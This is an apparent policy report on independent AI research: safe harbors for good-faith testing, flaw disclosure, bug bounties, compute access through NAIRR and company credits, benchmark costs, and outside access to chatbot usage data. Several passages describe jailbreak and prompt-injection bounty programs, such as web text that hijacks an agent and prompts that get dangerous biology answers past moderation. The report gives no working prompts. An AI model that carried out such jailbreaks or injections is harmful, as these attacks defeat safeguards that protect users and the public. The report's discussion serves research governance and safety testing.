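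Developers could instead adopt a standard safe harbor for AI research, which HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, published in January. Organizations that adopt it authorize good-faith testing of their AI systems, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties sue them. Under HackerOne's guidelines, an organization should not decide alone what counts as good faith and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. These terms are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement named no AI developer that had adopted the standard. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but its claim to be the sole judge of good faith contradicts the standard.

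### From discovery to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In 2025, Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a reporting procedure based on software security. If the Swahili group got dangerous answers, it would repeat the test to measure how often they appear, then fill out a standard report. The report identifies the system and the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and names the policies that the answers violate.

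The group would send the report to a proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to everyone the flaw may affect. That could include several developers, because similar models often share a weakness, and companies that host a model or build apps on it. The developers would try to reproduce the flaw and fix it. The public would learn of it after a delay. The center would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

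Without such a center, the researcher has to forward the report to each developer. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each company. Some researchers tell only one developer, and the others may never hear of the problem. Reporting systems such as FLARE-AI help only if developers respond to the reports.

Developers also control much of the timetable for publication. OpenAI requires bounty participants to keep vulnerabilities confidential until its security team authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, researchers could publish once the agreed period had ended.

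### Programs for selected researchers

Researchers can avoid breaking the terms by joining a developer's program, and some programs include free API credits. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that developers often didn't notify the applicants they rejected. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

The programs have multiplied since then. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers, for example, text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. This rule spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that could still harm many users. Jailbreaks are out of scope except in private campaigns, which researchers can apply to join.

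OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five dangerous biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and reviewed other applications. Participants had to keep all their prompts and findings confidential. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, shares its test questions only with accepted participants, and decides for itself whether the answers are harmful enough to earn a payment.

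These programs probably do find flaws, because the rewards are large and the targets are clear. They are much less useful to a government, because the developer chooses what to test and, under OpenAI's terms, participants cannot publish the results. An official can't tell from the announcement how many participants, if any, found a universal jailbreak.

Developers can also make exceptions to their terms. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and may approve one use without approving others. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences that let approved applicants work with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably considers this necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so a researcher planning a two-year study can't be sure that permission will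 last.

### Restricted releases and open-weight models

Researchers who have only a public account may no longer be able to test the abilities most worth testing in the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic announced that it expected to block Fable 5 from "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, until it could limit access to "known good actors". It acknowledged that security professionals do this work every day. An uninvited researcher could test whether the block holds, if the terms allowed it, but could not measure what the model can do without the block.

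A reported jailbreak can also affect people who had nothing to do with it. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic described a US government directive affecting access to Fable 5. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders with permission to try the technique on several models could have checked this account, which comes from the company the decision went against.

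Researchers can avoid some of these obstacles by running a model with published weights on their own machines, where no developer can suspend them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is roughly right, open models are recent enough for researchers to test whether an attack works in principle, or whether safety training removes a dangerous ability or only hides it. If they found a weakness in Swahili in an open model, they would have good reason to suspect that closed models have it too.

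Testing an open model would not show how often a particular closed product refuses, because the open model lacks that product's filters, system prompt and monitoring. A four-month lag is also long compared with the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February, so researchers waiting for an open model as capable as Opus 4.5 would still have been waiting when Opus 4.6 came out. The lag behind models that developers restrict or use only internally is presumably longer.

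Open weights can come with legal conditions too. Longpre and colleagues report that under Meta's Llama 2 license, users lost their rights to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation.

### Developers' reasons for the restrictions

Privacy is the concern that a safe harbor addresses best. Security researchers already accept that they must leave other people's data alone, and a group that sends its own prompts to a chatbot will rarely see such data. The exception is research that gets a model to repeat its training data, which may include personal information. Researchers doing this work would need clear rules on what they may store and publish.

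Developers also fear that attackers will copy published research. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks reflects this. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless example from common tutorials as CJS-0. The usual answer is to delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw. But OpenAI argues that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", so 90 days may pass without a fix. Researchers could publish the failure rate and withhold the prompt, but this would make their work harder to check. Keeping the whole result secret is harder to defend, because attackers may find a lasting flaw on their own, and customers and regulators need to know that it exists.

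Misuse is the most difficult problem, since a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. The legal safe harbor limits this problem by protecting only people who can show afterward that they followed the rules. The technical safe harbor is riskier. If someone posing as a researcher obtains working instructions for a pathogen, they will still have them after the account is closed a week later. Registration and a university's backing make this less likely, but someone can steal a university's access keys. Longpre and colleagues think the problem can be solved but say the trade-off needs more empirical study. A reasonable compromise would require prior independent approval for research on the most dangerous subjects, such as pathogens, and let researchers test for bias, privacy leaks and most other flaws without it.

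## Who supplies the computing power

A researcher with permission to test a model still has to pay for the tests. The cost depends on whether the study queries a closed model, runs and alters a model with published weights, or trains new models. Support that suits one kind of study can be useless for another.

### Querying, altering and training models

Querying a closed model takes money but almost no hardware. The developer charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If a short answer costs one cent, the group comparing refusals in English and Swahili can send 5,000 prompts in each language for $100. At the same price, the three million failure-free trials needed to establish that a failure rate is below one in a million would cost $30,000. A task that keeps a model working for hours costs far more than a short answer. A government needs this kind of research to find out how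 a closed product behaves, including whether its filters work and whether an update has made it less safe.

To run an open-weight model themselves, researchers need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Weights often take up two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes. The H100, a common Nvidia data-center GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two. Retraining all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. For this model, that is 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 H100s. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. Researchers with enough GPUs to retrain a model can measure how easily someone could strip its safeguards, which a government should know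 before deciding whether to restrict publishing weights.

Controlled experiments require researchers to train their own models. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether removing virology papers from the training data stops a model from helping with pathogens. Researchers can train one model with the papers and another without them, keeping everything else the same. Comparing two commercial models would not settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways.

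The computing power such an experiment needs depends mostly on the size of the models. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text. A model with one billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do this in four or five days. The researchers need at least two models, and preferably several of each kind to rule out chance.

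Most universities lack the computing power to train larger models. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research center CSET, estimated that the equivalent of 5,000 fully used H100 GPUs could train Meta's Llama 2-70B in about two days. That is 240,000 GPU-hours, or 600,000 at a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed. The University of Pittsburgh's research computing center, CRCD, delivered 542,690 compute hours on its GPU cluster in all of fiscal year 2026. University researchers therefore have to run most controlled experiments on small models, and a result from a model with one billion weights may not hold for a frontier model.

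### What repeated runs cost

Testing what the strongest models can do is expensive even when the researchers need no hardware. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning. Each attempt can cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours, so one attempt at every problem costs at most $20,400 per model. Of the five models Epoch ran, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two.

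Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Much of that money went to attempts that failed. Epoch ran Astra 172 times on 56 of the remaining problems, and it solved none of them.

Repeated runs are still worth paying for, because the result of a single attempt depends heavily on luck. Astra solved one problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three. If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem, a single attempt will fail 67 percent of the time, but four attempts will all fail only about 20 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that Epoch runs models four times per problem on another of its mathematics benchmarks. Doing the same here would cost four times as much as running each problem once.

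| Plan for the 68 problems | Attempts | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt each | 68 | $20,400 |
| One model, four attempts each | 272 | $81,600 |
| Five models, one attempt each | 340 | $102,000 |
| Five models, four attempts each | 1,360 | $408,000 |

A university group with $100,000 a year for testing could not quite afford one pass with all five models. It could run one model four times, but would have no other model's results to compare. Grants for this kind of work can be smaller. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to Epoch for work on its main FrontierMath benchmark, including a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do. That would cover three passes through the Erdős problems.

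Costs are also hard to predict. Astra solved one problem six times, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they metered Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra cost about twice as much, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. The 65 failures in the benchmark run must therefore have cost more than $35,000, although Epoch puts the whole run at roughly $20,000, close to the intended cap. A group with a fixed grant might have run out of money halfway through the run.

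A test's budget also affects what a government can conclude from it. Astra scored 3 percent with $300 per problem, and some of its later solutions cost more than that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Newer models may explain part of the increase, but an official who took 3 percent as the limit of what AI could do would have been wrong within two months. The same mistake would be more dangerous in a test of cyberattacks, because an attacker may have more to spend than the evaluator.

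### Public supply

The main public program in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Researchers can apply to it for supercomputer time, cloud services, data and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

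In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center for the permanent program. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a five-year, $35 million award. The center will coordinate the suppliers, build a single portal and train users. The award does not pay for new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call. The center should make existing machines easier to use, but researchers who need more GPUs will depend on other budgets.

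CSET put the NAIRR pilot's initial capacity in 2024 at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. But one machine, the Summit supercomputer, provided 87.5 percent of it and was due to close that October, leaving the equivalent of only about 600. Meta alone intended to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. By January 2026 the public machines were newer. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or similar chips and more than 2,000 older GPUs. These totals probably overstate what NAIRR users can get, since some of the machines also serve other research.

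NAIRR users would get about 12 million GPU-hours a year if they had all 1,360 of the newer chips day and night, but researchers requested nearly 100 million in the pilot's first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. Some applicants presumably asked for more than they needed, and the requests may cover slower chips, but the difference is still very large. Research-intensive universities made 69 percent of the requests, and nonprofits, which include most of the specialist evaluators, made 5 percent.

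Applicants must work through an eligible organization in the United States, although most resources do not require US citizenship. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, lists as eligible universities, nonprofits, government agencies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants. Projects must involve AI, and researchers must make their results openly available. These rules suit outside safety researchers fairly well, and the program's priorities include the security and interpretability of AI. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) describes one project in which Cornell researchers tested how well AI models could untie knots in a simulation and found that performance declined as the knots became more complex.

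The timetable is a bigger problem. Dahan and colleagues say researchers submit a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers assess it, and successful applicants hear within three months. Account setup takes another one to three weeks, and researchers must use the award within 12 months. This schedule is reasonable for a long study of an open model, but too slow for a week-long pre-release test. NAIRR also offers a start-up award, with a decision within two weeks, but it covers only one resource for up to three months.

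Other governments have also built public computing resources. The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia GPUs. The European Union's AI factories offer time on publicly funded supercomputers, particularly to startups and small companies. An outside evaluator would need to check whether safety research qualifies and whether approval would come early enough to finish the study on time.

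### Support from companies

NAIRR depends partly on companies. NSF's *NAIRR Pilot*, an early presentation, describes the pilot as relying on federal agencies' resources and "in-kind contributions from industry". At the time, Congress had appropriated no money for the full program. NSF now counts more than 25 private-sector partners, including nonprofits, but its announcement does not give what share of the computing capacity they provide.

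One large gift came from Voltage Park, a cloud company, which pledged one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. This equals about 114 H100s running day and night for a year. With the GPUs running at 40 percent of peak speed, it would be enough to train one model like Llama 2-70B, but not the two needed for a controlled experiment.

Peer reviewers first judge the merit of each NAIRR proposal. A matching committee, on which every supplier has a representative, including the companies, then assigns the approved projects to resources. Researchers who ask only for government-funded resources can keep their proposals hidden from the other partners. A group that wants to use OpenAI credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models apparently does not have that option, so the company may learn of the study before it starts.

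NAIRR also offers "Deep Partnerships", in which companies work closely with researchers on selected projects. The possible subjects and expectations vary by company. Researchers may get expert help they could not otherwise afford, but the company has more influence over the work than if it had only donated GPU-hours.

Researchers cannot count on company support lasting. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", leaving Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners as the available cloud providers. ALCF warned applicants that the program might remove a resource once projects had used up the donated amount. Researchers who needed more time than they were originally awarded had to request a supplement, which was granted or refused at "the discretion of the resource provider", according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently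 Asked Questions*.

Outside NAIRR, developers also give API credits and grants directly to safety researchers, and usually choose the recipients themselves. API credits give the donor the most continuing control, because they work only on the donor's models and only while the account stays open, and the developer's monitoring could suspend it. Cloud credits can usually pay for several kinds of hardware and software, but only those the provider sells. Donors have less control over hardware once it belongs to the university, although the university then has to pay for electricity, repairs and staff. Cash grants let researchers use a competitor's model unless the terms forbid it, but the donor can decline to renew them.

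### How credits could steer research

A group with, say, $10,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits from one developer can afford to test that developer's model thoroughly and several rivals briefly. A regulator reading the results will learn much more about the donor's product than about the others. This imbalance might hurt the donor, since more thorough testing finds more faults. But it could also make the donor's model the standard one for research and leave a more dangerous model from a less generous company almost unexamined.

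Credits can also influence which questions researchers study. API credits pay for experiments on a finished model's behavior, but they can't buy the GPUs needed to train two models on different data. If credits are the easiest support to get, researchers have a reason to study finished models even when a training experiment would be more useful to a government. A group that hopes for more credits next year may also avoid topics it thinks would annoy the company providing them. The company can influence the research in both cases without rejecting a proposal or asking to see a draft.

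Microsoft's gift to NAIRR researchers leaves them more choice than some others do. They can use a catalog of more than a thousand models, including models from OpenAI and Hugging Face as well as Microsoft's own. This lets them compare developers, but only through Microsoft's cloud.

None of these arrangements proves that credits have changed what researchers study. Comparing researchers who receive credits with those who don't would not prove it either, because researchers who already want to study OpenAI's models are the most likely to ask for OpenAI credits. NAIRR might offer a better test, because it publishes information about each project's allocation and its application form has included a "Choose for me" option for researchers with no preferred resource. Someone could compare what these researchers studied after receiving company credits with what similar researchers studied after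 receiving time on a public machine. If the first group turned to the donor's models much more often, that would be reasonable evidence that the credits influenced their choice.

### Cash, vouchers and public clusters

Cash is the most flexible remedy because researchers can use it to buy API access from several developers, rent GPUs, or pay an engineer, which may be what a small group needs most. But companies may give much less cash than credits. Unused server time costs a provider less than its list price, so a developer willing to donate $100,000 of credits might donate only $20,000 in cash. A group that needs to run thousands of queries on the donor's model would then be better off with the credits.

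A voucher valid with any provider would keep much of this freedom while ensuring the money is spent on compute. A government or foundation could fund the vouchers, and independent reviewers could choose the recipients. The Swahili group could then spend the same amount on whichever chatbots it wanted to compare, and no developer could reward a favorable result with more support. Vouchers would have to cover GPU rental as well as API use, or they would favor studies of closed models just as API credits do. They should also allow for price changes. A $20,000 voucher would have covered little more than half of Epoch's benchmark run with Astra.

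Voucher holders would still be the developers' customers, subject to their terms of use. A developer could reject them or suspend their accounts. A voucher program could reduce this risk by admitting only providers that offer a safe harbor for good-faith research. That might exclude the companies whose models most need testing, so the program would probably have to make exceptions at first.

Public clusters protect researchers best when the researchers use open weights or train their own models, because no developer can then cut off their access. NAIRR applicants who use only public machines can also keep their plans from the companies. For a long study, these protections are worth a three-month wait. But public clusters are expensive to build and replace, as the closing of Summit shows, and a government can cut their budgets as easily as a company can end a gift.

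But public computing power doesn't give researchers the weights of a closed model. With 10,000 GPU-hours on a NAIRR machine, the Swahili group could run an open model in both languages, fine-tune it and look for the cause of any difference. To test whether a commercial chatbot has the same fault, the group would still have to use the developer's API. NAIRR lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its resources, but these companies provide use of their models on their own terms, without the weights. A larger budget doesn't give outsiders access to a model before its release either. Epoch could not have tested the pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cooperation, however many GPUs it had.

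## Data on how people use AI systems

More computing power lets outsiders run more tests, but tests only show how a model responds to prompts the researchers chose, not what the public asks, how often, or what people do with the answers. If the Swahili group finds that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one biology request in 50, it still doesn't know whether ten or ten thousand people a month make such requests in Swahili. A government needs both numbers to decide how urgently to act.

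Tests have the same limit in other areas. A benchmark can show that a model drafts good contracts, but not whether people sign them without asking a lawyer. An experiment on whether a chatbot's arguments change opinions also can't show how many voters discuss elections with one.

Conversations with closed models run through developers' servers, so developers hold records that could help researchers study how people use AI systems, but they don't keep all of them. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude's policy with new data training choices*, Anthropic keeps a consumer's conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train on them. Otherwise it deletes them within 30 days, unless it has flagged them for legal or policy reasons. A researcher who wants to study conversations from a year ago will therefore find mostly those of people who opted in to training.

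Outside researchers have two main substitutes for developers' logs. One is WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users lean toward casual and creative requests. The other is surveys, which can collect facts that people don't type into a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey study, found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. A developer's logs could hardly show this, since they don't record how often a user sees friends. But surveys depend on what people remember and admit, and this kind of finding doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the lower well-being.

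### The Anthropic pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside teams had studied its usage data. It believed no AI company had previously allowed a public, independent study of such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) names the teams as Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Each worked with about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

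The teams wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude answered each question for every conversation. Anthropic's software, called Anthropic Insights and formerly Clio, then counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and grouped similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, which Claude described in a few sentences. The software dropped any cluster with too few conversations or users. The teams received the counts and descriptions but never saw the conversations.

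Before the real run, the teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final questions, and its researchers read every cluster before sharing the results with the teams, who then had about 60 days to analyze the results.

The contracts limited Anthropic's review of the papers to four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and research accuracy. The teams could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Research accuracy is the easiest ground to abuse, because a company can call an unwelcome interpretation inaccurate. According to Anthropic's appendix to the post, the company used that ground only to request corrections to descriptions of its method.

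Anthropic had more influence before the teams started writing. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and made the final decision on which results to share. It removed or redacted clusters covering 4.28 percent of the conversations for Stanford, 3.85 percent for Oxford and 2.96 percent for METR. It also withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading.

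Anthropic says that the redactions cover how users got around its safeguards, and that it shared most other evidence of misuse. The Stanford team, however, says the redactions removed conversations that broke the usage policies. On either account, a government can't learn much from the data about how people defeat Claude's safeguards. It also can't use the data to find very rare harms. A problem that affects one conversation in 100,000 would appear two or three times in the sample, probably too few to form a cluster.

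Privacy is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in credits to try to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare behavior from researchers.

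The company has published the exact outputs the teams received, so other researchers can check the analysis, but not whether Claude classified the conversations correctly.

### What the three teams found

Only the Stanford team's paper had appeared by early December 2026, when Anthropic still listed the other two teams' work as unfinished. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website to study how serious people's tasks were, who directed the work, and where it went wrong.

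A task counted as "consequential" if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo, or carried a high cost inside an organization. "High-stakes" tasks were irreversible or had severe public, financial or legal effects. Together, the two categories made up 56 percent of assessable tasks. Anthropic's post reports this as over half of Claude conversations, but about a third of the conversations contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37 percent. Similarly, Claude taught the user something in 67 percent of the conversations assessed for teaching, but in 47 percent of all conversations.

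In 72 percent of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. Claude worked mostly on its own in 59 percent of conversations about making slide decks, but in 5 percent of those about personal medical questions. Users copied answers unchanged less often as the stakes rose. But they reworked Claude's output less on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones, and more often just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether it does, because a user may take a contract to a lawyer after closing the chat.

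About half of the conversations contained friction, which the team defined broadly enough to include a vague request or a round of clarification. The model alone caused 39 percent of these cases and the user 19 percent. In the rest, their errors compounded each other. Many of the episodes helped users clarify what they wanted, so a regulator would be wrong to treat the total as a failure rate.

In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude rated both its own behavior and the user's mood from the same text, so the ratings may agree partly because one influenced the other. Even if the link is real, it may be because cheerful users draw warmer replies.

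METR is studying how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves its users. Anthropic chose a sampling period spanning a model release so that METR could compare versions. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines the "time savings factor" as the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the estimated time with it. For example, a task estimated to take six hours without Claude and two hours with it has a factor of three.

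For the pilot, Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such estimates with known times from a previous study of developers and found that they were correlated. This is encouraging, but if every estimate were exactly twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the time savings factor would be twice what it should be. Comparing models is safer because the same exaggeration would affect both. In preliminary results, METR found that newer models save considerably more time, but it would still need to rule out that users give them different work.

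### How classification errors distort the counts

Suppose a team uses a classifier to count conversations that involve a mental health crisis, and the true rate is 1 percent, or 2,500 conversations in a sample of 250,000. The classifier flags 90 percent of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
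|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,250 | 4,950 | 7,200 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 242,550 | 242,800 |
| Total | 2,500 | 247,500 | 250,000 |

The team would report a rate of 2.88 percent, almost three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged conversations would be real crises. This would happen even though the classifier isn't especially bad, because ordinary conversations outnumber crises by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real crises.

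A team that knows the error rates can correct the count:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, or 1 percent. But the result depends heavily on the team's estimate of the specificity. With an estimate of 97.5 percent, the formula gives 0.4 percent, and with 99 percent it gives 2.1 percent.

To find the error rates, a team has to read and label a sample of conversations from the same product and period, without seeing the classifier's answers. With about 3,000 ordinary conversations, the team could measure a specificity of 98 percent to within half a percentage point, but the true rate of crises could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. Measuring the sensitivity would also take a few hundred real crises. A random sample of 3,000 conversations contains only about 30, so the team would have to add and label more flagged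 conversations, then adjust the estimate for the additions. It should repeat this for each language or country it compares.

The Stanford team had much less than this. For each question, its members labeled ten WildChat conversations and compared their answers with those of a small Claude model, which at first agreed 56 percent of the time. They reworded the questions until the model agreed 100 percent of the time on the same conversations. A classifier that is right only 74 percent of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts, and rewording the questions to fit those ten makes a perfect score even more likely. The team then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to check that the answers varied enough to be useful.

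Classifier errors distort the headline results less than they distort a count of rare crises. If half of all conversations were consequential, the classifier in the example would flag 46 percent. The comparisons between countries are more doubtful. Across 19 countries, Shao and colleagues found that users sought understanding more often where a national index rated the government as more ready for AI. That pattern may be real, but it could also arise because Claude recognizes requests for understanding more reliably in some languages than in others.

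Anthropic's guidance warns that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one. The instructions for describing clusters also favor naming harms clearly, so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster labeled "overconfidence." When Anthropic checked the software in 2024, clusters failed to describe about 3 percent of their conversations clearly. That check covered only conversation topics, not judgments about Claude's behavior or users' emotions, which outside researchers often care about. Anthropic advises against using the open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is.

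Outside researchers can't fix this unless someone reads conversations. Users could volunteer theirs for labeling, although volunteers may differ from other users. Or an independent team could label a sample on the developer's premises and publish only the error rates.

### What developers publish about their own users

Most large studies of real usage come from AI developers. Anthropic's Economic Index began in February 2025 with more than four million conversations. Techzine's *How Anthropic's Claude is actually being used* reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2 percent of them, although such jobs employ 3.4 percent of American workers. Anthropic inferred occupations from what people asked, so a student debugging homework could count toward programming. The Index also left out the API, which many businesses use.

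Claude's users aren't typical of all chatbot users either. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming, reported that more than 70 percent of consumer messages were unrelated to work. A labor ministry that relied only on Claude usage data would probably overestimate the importance of programmers.

Different definitions make even studies of the same product hard to combine. The first Index classified 57 percent of use as "augmentation", meaning that people worked with Claude rather than handing over the task. By November 2025 the figure was 52 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Six months later, the Stanford team's figure for human-led work was 72 percent, but the team used a different scale, so the higher figure doesn't show that people took back control. For example, the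 Index counts a programmer who keeps feeding errors back to Claude as automating the task, while the Stanford scale might count the same programmer as leading it.

Developers do publish unwelcome results. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to verify facts when Claude produced a finished document or program, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has also used 1.5 million conversations to study how Claude might weaken people's control over their own decisions. The newsletter theslowai reports that the study's classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95 percent of the time. Sensitivity and specificity would be more informative, because if a harm affects 1 percent of conversations, a classifier that never flags anything would still agree with human labels on a random sample 99 percent of the time.

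A developer's interest shows more easily in how it interprets the data. In its study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that users' language usually became more positive as they talked, and suggested that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But as eWeek notes, the company cautioned that it had measured expressed language, not lasting well-being. Someone can leave every conversation happier and still see less of their friends each month, a pattern that *Living with AI Companions* describes. An outside team with the same data might have put that possibility first.

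Outside researchers need access to usage data partly to ask questions the developer would not. METR's pilot study overlaps with Anthropic's own analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a second opinion, but it can decline the next proposal from outside researchers.

### The Meta election studies

Social media researchers have already tried working with a company on its own data. In 2020, Meta agreed to let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

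Although Meta paid for the research, the academics accepted no money from it. As further safeguards, they registered their plans before seeing results and controlled the study designs, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw data. The academics could not access that data, but they could check the code and watch analyses run on a shared screen. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years, including more than 500 hours of meetings.

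The project could change what a random group of users saw, which no ordinary researcher can do. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with feeds in reverse chronological order. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content, but more political and untrustworthy content. In the first experiments, changes to the feed did not reduce polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another experiment, in which removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

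Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but argued in *Science* that it should not be a model for future projects because the academics had "independence by permission." In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained that Meta let the academics test existing features or turn them off, but not invent new ones that might reduce polarization. One team asked for data on who follows whom and thought the answer was no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have had network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. However, former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

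Meta also influenced which papers were published first. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments early, after telling Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. They had an innocent reason to recommend this, because experiments are quicker to analyze. But the first headlines, in July 2023, suggested that Facebook was not the problem. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner and *Science* both thought he had overstated the findings.

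A year later, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a bigger problem with the feed experiment. Meta had changed the ordinary feed, which Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one, while the experiment was running. It made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm between September 24 and December 23, 2020, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them in their paper. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent around that time.

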